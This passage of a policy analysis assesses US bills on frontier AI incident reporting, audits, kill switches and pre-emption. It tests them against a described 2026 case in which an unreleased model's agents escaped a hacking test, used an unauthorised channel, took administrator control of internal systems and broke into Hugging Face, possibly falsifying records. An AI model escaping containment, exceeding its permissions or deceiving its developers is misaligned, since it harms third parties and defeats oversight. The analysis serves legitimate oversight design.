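Kolt and colleagues look for four qualities in a government recipient of these reports: secure storage, technical competence, the legal power to act, and independence. No American agency clearly has all four. CAISI has the expertise but few staff, and the White House has restricted what it publishes. The Commerce Department's export office is used to handling confidential company records but has less experience testing models.

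They also suggest sending different information to different bodies, such as reports of biological risks to biosecurity experts. A single office that receives everything and passes parts of it on would be simpler. A developer dealing with a serious incident shouldn't have to work out which of four agencies to call, and Congress would know which office to ask if a report went missing.

Getting the report from the agency to Congress needs explicit wording. A clause might read:

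> The agency shall send each report in full to the chair and ranking member of every committee named in this Act within five working days of receiving it. If a report describes an incident or a significant change, the agency shall notify them within 24 hours. On the day it files a report, the developer shall tell the same members that it has done so.

Naming the ranking member gives the minority the same information as the majority, which matters because the minority is about to become the majority. The last sentence protects Congress if an agency holds back a report. The developer's notice could be one line with nothing secret in it, but the committees would know that a report existed and could ask for it by date.

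The natural recipients of the reports are the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and both intelligence committees. Details of how a company guards its weights could stay at the agency, where members and cleared staff could read but not copy them. The agency should also send the committees a short quarterly note on what has changed across the industry, since few members will read the reports.

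### What to publish

Charnock and his colleagues recommend a public report in general terms and a more detailed confidential one for the regulator. The public could learn, for example, that a company uses unreleased models to write training data, and the regulator could learn which models and how much anyone checks their work. Details about computing power may need particular care, because a developer that saw a rival shift its chips to automated research might feel pressure to do the same.

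Another option, which Chan and colleagues suggest for confidential data, is to report industry-wide totals. These provide limited confidentiality when only five companies report, because each can subtract its own figure and make a fair guess at who accounts for the rest. Congress therefore still needs the figures for each company.

Legislators also have to decide who controls redactions. OpenAI's blueprint allows "appropriate redactions" for security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and Khan objects that these categories could cover almost anything. She proposes that companies file a complete version with the regulator and that someone other than the company settle disputes over what to remove. The regulator could then check whether a redaction in the public version protects a real secret or only hides something embarrassing.

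### Who checks it, and the penalty

If nobody checks a report, it may be no better than a letter. Charnock and his colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify a report without access to the company's systems, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later prove them wrong. This seems optimistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic both left gaps in their answers to Representative Greg Casar, and a written record does not expose an omission until someone finds the missing fact.

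OpenAI's blueprint would have each large developer hire an independent auditor every year. The developer would be paying the firm that judges it, and Khan adds that hardly anyone is yet qualified to do the work. She suggests that government inspectors might be faster and more independent, since they would have about five companies to cover. An inspector could check a random sample of a hundred model runs each quarter to see whether the company had counted the near misses in them.

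Penalties should make hiding an incident cost more than reporting it. A fixed fine of $1 million would mean little to a company with $20 billion in revenue, whereas a fine of 1 per cent of revenue would be $200 million. Congress could also require a named executive to certify each report, as it did for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under that act, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

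A reporting duty should treat near misses more leniently. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for aviation, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar rule could spare AI developers a fine for a near miss they report promptly. Kolt and colleagues would go further and protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports. A sensible limit would keep the report itself out of court but let victims use the underlying logs and emails. Otherwise a company could report an incident mainly to avoid paying damages.

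### Objections

Developers worry that reports will leak. A file describing every frontier company's security would certainly attract spies, and the Constitution protects members of Congress for what they disclose in legislative work. An agency can reduce the risk by collecting less of the most dangerous material, since it rarely needs working attack code or a full description of a company's security measures. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority already commit a crime, and the statute could exempt the reports from public records requests. Some risk would remain, but the government already handles weapons designs and tax returns under similar rules.

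The objection about burden is easier to answer. The 2024 estimate of 5,000 hours a year is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. Reports on near misses and internal use would take more time, especially in the first year, when a company might have to list all its internal models. But the largest developers already write system cards and state filings, and could reuse much of that work. Anthropic praised California's law for exempting smaller companies, and a federal law could exempt them too.

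Companies might also argue that compulsory reports violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. This argument has succeeded against some disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a social media company against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report facts confidentially to a regulator is less likely to be struck down. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress would therefore do well to ask for dates, counts and computing power, and to be careful about making companies publish opinions on contested questions.

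Another danger is that nobody reads the reports. By 1995 agencies had to send Congress so many periodic reports that it passed a law ending many of them. But five developers filing quarterly would produce only 20 regular reports a year, plus notices of incidents and changes. If every report used the same numbered fields, one analyst could compare a new report with the developer's previous one in an afternoon. The agency should have to name the official who makes these comparisons.

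Any threshold Congress chooses will become outdated. An agency could revise it every year, though Khan points out that binding rules normally require public notice and comment, which takes months. Congress can reduce the problem by requiring any company that has met the threshold to keep reporting until it shows that it no longer trains advanced models. The major developers would then stay covered even if the computing threshold became obsolete, and only newcomers could avoid reporting.

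The most awkward objection is that a duty to report bad results may discourage companies from looking for them. Kolt and colleagues raise this about safety tests, and it applies equally to monitoring. This is another reason to have companies report on the form how many runs they checked, since a sudden drop would give the agency reason to call.

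## The bills before Congress, tested against a real incident

Several bills in Congress would make frontier developers report incidents, submit to outside checks, or both. None appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. One way to compare them is to suppose each had been in force in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach, and might have required it to report earlier trouble before the breach happened. But any report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and Congress would not have received a copy.

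### What is on the table

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Who would carry it out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Require safety frameworks, incident reports and audits; allow emergency orders | A new under secretary of commerce and licensed private verifiers | Introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees |
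| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Trahan | Widen incident reporting; add disclosure and audits on recursive self-improvement | The Commerce Department and private verifiers | Obernolte has not signed on |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Set binding safety standards; test models before internal or public use | CAISI and government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
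| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Require approval before a model's release | A new Commerce regulator and private verifiers | Announced by 4 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require ways to suspend or shut down advanced systems | The developers themselves | Introduced on 23 July |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | George Whitesides (D) and others | Track how far AI systems develop their own successors | CAISI | Proposed since July |
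| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Require government testing before a model reaches the market | The Energy Department | Pending since 2025 |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The paper calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest in terms of the power it would give the government over developers, which is a separate question from how much Congress would learn.

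The AI Incident Reporting Act and the American AI Security Act are also pending. As with the other bills, legislators can ask whether the reporting duty covers a model still in testing, what event starts the reporting period, and whether anyone in Congress sees the report.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model it deploys.

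The second tier covers companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside firm every year to check that they follow it. They must send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same three years, and almost certainly includes OpenAI. Companies in this tier must hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate.

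The new under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a newcomer built a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only a new law could cover it. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary, so senators would apparently have no confirmation hearing where they could get a promise to share information.

The duties would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the department would have until 28 August to set up a channel for incident reports. If it licensed the first verifier that same day, developers in the top tier would have a year to hire one, and the first six-monthly report might not arrive until early 2029.

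### Would OpenAI have had to report the breach?

The July bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and harm on a catastrophic scale, don't fit what is known about the breach. The third is "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Unlike California's law, the bill does not require the loss of control to cause death or injury. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted the same difference in the June draft that the bill came from.

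An attack that went on for days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible sounds like loss of control. The company could argue that it never lost control because it could have ended the test at any time. That argument is weak, since nobody can control something they don't know is happening, but a lawyer would still make it. The bill does not clearly let the under secretary define "loss of control" by regulation, so Congress would do better to define it in the bill.

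The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an "evaluation designed to elicit such behavior" doesn't count. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception, so falsified records of the agents' own actions could still have counted if they showed enough extra risk.

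The main model was an unreleased prototype, but that probably would not have excused OpenAI either. The bill covers models "made available or used" in commerce, and the incident form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI might have argued that a prototype under test was not in commercial use, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was also involved.

The deadline is harder to determine, because a developer has 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, and OpenAI learned the facts in stages.

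| What OpenAI knew, and when | Report due | Compared with the break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: an agent was using an unauthorised message board, and others had reached the internet | 29 May | 43 days before |
| 27 June: a security alert led staff to the hacking test | 30 June | 11 days before |
| 5 July: agents had administrator-level control of an internal service | 8 July | 3 days before |
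| 20 July: its own agents had attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 12 days after |

The May sighting may have looked like ordinary misbehaviour. But by 5 July staff knew that agents had taken over part of the company's own systems, which is a fairly strong reason to count the reporting deadline from that date. A report on 8 July might not have prevented the break-in, since an official would have had to read it, understand it and object within three days. But OpenAI's staff might have been slower to restart the tests on 7 July if they also had to decide whether to tell the government.

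OpenAI would more likely have chosen the last date. Its report would then have been due two days after it told the public.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per day of violation. If the report was due on 8 July and OpenAI filed it on 23 July, the penalty for the 15-day delay could reach $15 million, which is not much for a company in the top tier.

### What the report would contain, and who would read it

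The developer must report only the date, why the incident is critical and whether it involved internal use, though the under secretary can require more by regulation. As written, the bill would not have required OpenAI to say how many agents took part, what instructions they had, who approved the restart or how many other runs anyone had checked. Most of Representative Greg Casar's 23 questions would have remained unanswered.

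The bill's rules on honesty also have a gap. They forbid a developer to convey a "false impression" in the public report on a new model, but not in incident reports, which only the ordinary law on false statements would cover.

The bill would do more after the first report. The under secretary could order a new assessment after an incident, and the verifier would have a legal right of access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. METR and Redwood Research had no such right when they reviewed the breach.

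Inside the government, only staff who needed to know would see the incident report. State attorneys general could sign up to receive copies. Congress would get an annual report with anonymised totals, the first by 1 January 2028. If such reports had existed in 2026, members would have learned how many incidents developers had reported around 1 January 2027, 174 days after the break-in, and the report would not have named OpenAI.

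When the bill came out, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the statement from Lori Trahan's office. Under the bill, however, the report on the breach would have stayed private unless a committee asked for it or OpenAI chose to discuss the breach publicly.

Congress would hear much sooner if the government issued an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce would have to send the order and the reasons for it to the Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce and both Judiciary committees within three days. But an emergency order requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, and probably no one would have found such a risk in July. Drafters could fix most of the problem by applying the same three-day rule to incident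 reports and adding the House Science and intelligence committees to the list.

Trahan's revision may help. It would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits on recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Wider reporting could make the argument over "loss of control" unnecessary, but it would not help Congress much unless the revision also changes who gets the reports.

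### The Kill Switch Act and structured testing

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted its models were responsible. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users.

The bill excludes structured testing, for a decent reason. Developers have to put models in tempting or dangerous situations to find out how the models will behave. If every piece of bad behaviour in a sealed test had legal consequences, companies might run fewer or easier tests. But the Hugging Face breach began in a test, so whether the bill would cover it depends on how far the exclusion reaches.

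If the exclusion covers anything a model does while a test is running, OpenAI could say that its agents were in a structured test throughout, including the days they spent inside another company's systems. OpenAI's worst known incident would then fall outside the law because it began in a test. If the exclusion covers only what happens inside the environment that the developer built, it would have stopped applying when the first agent reached the internet without permission.

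The developer's intentions are a poor guide to which reading should apply. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a real attack for a simulation, Anthropic could honestly have said that it was running a structured test, but the victims were no better off. Drafters could make the exclusion depend on what the model reached:

> Structured testing does not include any action that reaches a computer system, account or person outside the test environment without authorisation, whether or not the developer knew that the model could do so.

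Even without the exclusion, a kill switch would have made little difference here, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test in June but saw no need to. The bill is better suited to cases where a developer wants to stop a model but can't. To cover cases like OpenAI's, a law would also have to require companies to record each decision not to use the switch and the name of the person who made it.

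### The other bills and the breach

The SAFE AI Act might have put a government employee close enough to notice the incident. Hashim and his co-authors say it would embed evaluators in the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. OpenAI's test came before any deployment of the prototype, so it could have gone wrong before the evaluators began theirs. The draft bill would work much better in a case like this if it let the evaluators see the company's own tests and security alerts as they happened.

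The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could have sued the developer and demanded its emails and logs. Congress could have read whatever became public, but companies usually settle such cases, and a settlement can keep the documents secret.

This bill goes further on foresight than any of the others. Under it, CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and his colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

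The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is delay. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other provisions would not start for 18 months. If the Act passed on 1 March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, so it would not have applied for approval. The company would presumably have needed approval for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the breach would have given the regulator a strong reason to review that model again, but only if someone had told the regulator about the breach.

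Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a similar gap. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that any developer using more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing program or face daily fines. The tests would look for loss of control and "scheming behavior", both highly relevant to the breach. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, which is more than most of the other bills appear to demand. But the bill makes testing a condition of reaching the market, and the department would struggle to request a prototype it didn't know existed.

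That bill does leave one decision to Congress. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if both chambers approved it by joint resolution. This would stop an agency from quietly exempting a company, although Congress might take years to agree on an update.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI monitor how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models, according to Whitesides's office. It isn't aimed at break-ins. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. CAISI can track this development only if developers give it data about their own research, so a duty to supply that data matters more than the instruction to monitor.

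### Whether federal law should displace state law

The most contested issue in these bills has been pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO among those who scrutinised that provision, and two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters.

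The July bill narrowed the clause preempting state law to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The change won over Public Knowledge, according to Lori Trahan's office. But these three subjects matter most for oversight. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

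Supporters of pre-emption have a good practical case. In 2027 a developer with a serious incident could owe reports to both California and New York, with different deadlines and definitions. A federal law without pre-emption would add a third report while the same few engineers were trying to stop the incident. In the release from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters argues for uniform standards instead of fifty different ones. Frontier models also raise national security questions, and state governments have neither the clearances nor the responsibility to handle them. Congress has its own reason to favour a federal system, because it has a much better claim to the Commerce Department's files than to California's.

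Opponents answer that the states acted when Congress did not, and that pre-emption could leave the country with less information than it has now. The July text supports them on timing, because its pre-emption clause would take effect at enactment, while the federal reporting channel could take 180 days to set up. If the bill had become law on 1 June 2026, OpenAI might not have had to report to anyone in July. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

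Enforcement is also a concern. State attorneys general could sue under the July bill, but a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would put theirs on hold. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case against it to keep the states' suits on hold until that case ended.

The clause's wording is also ambiguous. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that obligations already in force when the bill passes are not new. The sponsors clearly intend the clause to cover them, but a court would have to decide.

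Anthropic had defended state laws in the absence of a strong federal one, but in October CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the company was privately promoting a draft that would override some state laws. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says these include state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The two positions are consistent only if the draft would be a strong federal law. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argues that it would not, and that Anthropic was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to trade important state laws for transparency with little enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways.

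Opponents of pre-emption seem to be winning for now. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three leading bills displaces stronger state laws, which they consider a remarkable change. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard for the states, and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

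A floor creates its own disputes, because it is not always obvious which law is stronger. California gives developers 15 days to report and covers loss of control only if it causes an injury, while the July bill gives them 72 hours and does not require an injury. Another state might demand a fuller report but allow a month for it. Congress could avoid some of these disputes, and reduce developers' paperwork, by letting a company satisfy a state's reporting law with a copy of its federal report, as long as the report covers everything the state asks for.

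### Licensing or disclosure

The argument for licensing starts with OpenAI's staff, who had worrying information in June and July and carried on. A licence would let a regulator that does not profit from going ahead decide whether to continue, before any harm occurs, while a duty to disclose leaves that decision with the company. Licensing should also produce better answers than Casar got, because a regulator can withhold approval until the company replies.

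People who prefer disclosure to licensing doubt that the government knows what to approve. Nobody has settled how safe a frontier model must be or how to measure it, and a licensing test written in 2027 could soon become a formality that companies train their models to pass. Licensing would also make hospitals and network defenders wait longer for useful systems.

They also fear political abuse, because a president with licensing power could force any developer he disliked to withdraw its models. The events of June 2026 give them a strong example. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its two newest models. Members of both parties questioned the legal basis. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

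The FRONTIER Act includes safeguards against that danger. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company would get a hearing and could challenge a final order in court. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

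Anthropic's draft would go further. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. This would better guard against a vindictive president but would take longer when a model is already spreading. Anthropic has an obvious interest here after what happened in June, though Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously could still want weaker powers for an executive they distrust.

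Congress would need a reporting duty under either system. A regulator that only approves releases won't hear about a prototype that stays inside the company, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Congress could add licensing later, once good reporting is in place and there is some evidence about which models need it. Starting with licensing would mean setting standards with very little data.

### Government testers or private auditors

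Government testers don't have to please a client, they can get security clearances, and their reports are federal records that a committee can request. Jacobs argues for using them on the grounds that no industry gets to police itself. But putting evaluators inside five companies would require a much larger agency than CAISI, and the White House would still control it.

Private verifiers could draw on people who don't want to work for the government. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that a testing method fixed in statute would quickly go out of date. It says competing verifiers could keep improving their methods and would lose their licences if their work proved inadequate. Even Fathom wants the FRONTIER Act to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

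The usual objection is that the company picks and pays its own verifier. The July bill has some sensible protections against this. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the industry, send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and describe any limits on its access. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two other provisions are less reassuring. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without some immunity, but this much removes a strong reason to be careful. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify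 a lot of danger, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act because auditors would be employed continuously and have better access to information, though he sees problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

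The best arrangement for Congress is probably to have private verifiers do most of the work and a government team repeat a random sample of it. The team could be fairly small, and a verifier that went easy on its clients would risk being caught. The July bill already requires the Government Accountability Office to report to two committees every year on whether verifiers are independent. That report would be far more useful if it included the results of some repeated tests.

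### Prospects with a divided government

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments to binding law. According to CSIS, the administration's policy centres on winning the race with China and removing regulation it considers burdensome. The policy was set out in an action plan in July 2025, an executive order that December and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. The best argument for it is that statutes are slow to change, and a mistake in one would hold back American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on. In September, Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

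But the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to restrict another. It seems to object less to federal control than to Congress setting the terms. If so, Trump may dislike the FRONTIER Act's limits on presidential action as much as its duties on companies.

All the pending bills will lapse on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to start again. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As of early December, neither appears to have happened.

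In the new Congress, Democrats can pass a bill alone in the House but not in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if they hold 260 House seats, 30 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican sponsors for the July FRONTIER Act, but Trahan may lose some of them because of her changes.

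Public opinion could move others. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in 2026 in which 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, has argued that his party should respond to these concerns with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

Reporting has better prospects than licensing because more of the industry already accepts it. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo believes both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside auditing. A reporting clause is also short enough to attach to a bill the president needs. Lawmakers are already trying to add chip export restrictions to this year's defence bill, with support from Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump might veto a licensing law but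 still sign next year's defence bill with a 72-hour reporting rule in it, especially if his own Super Intelligence Force had recommended one.
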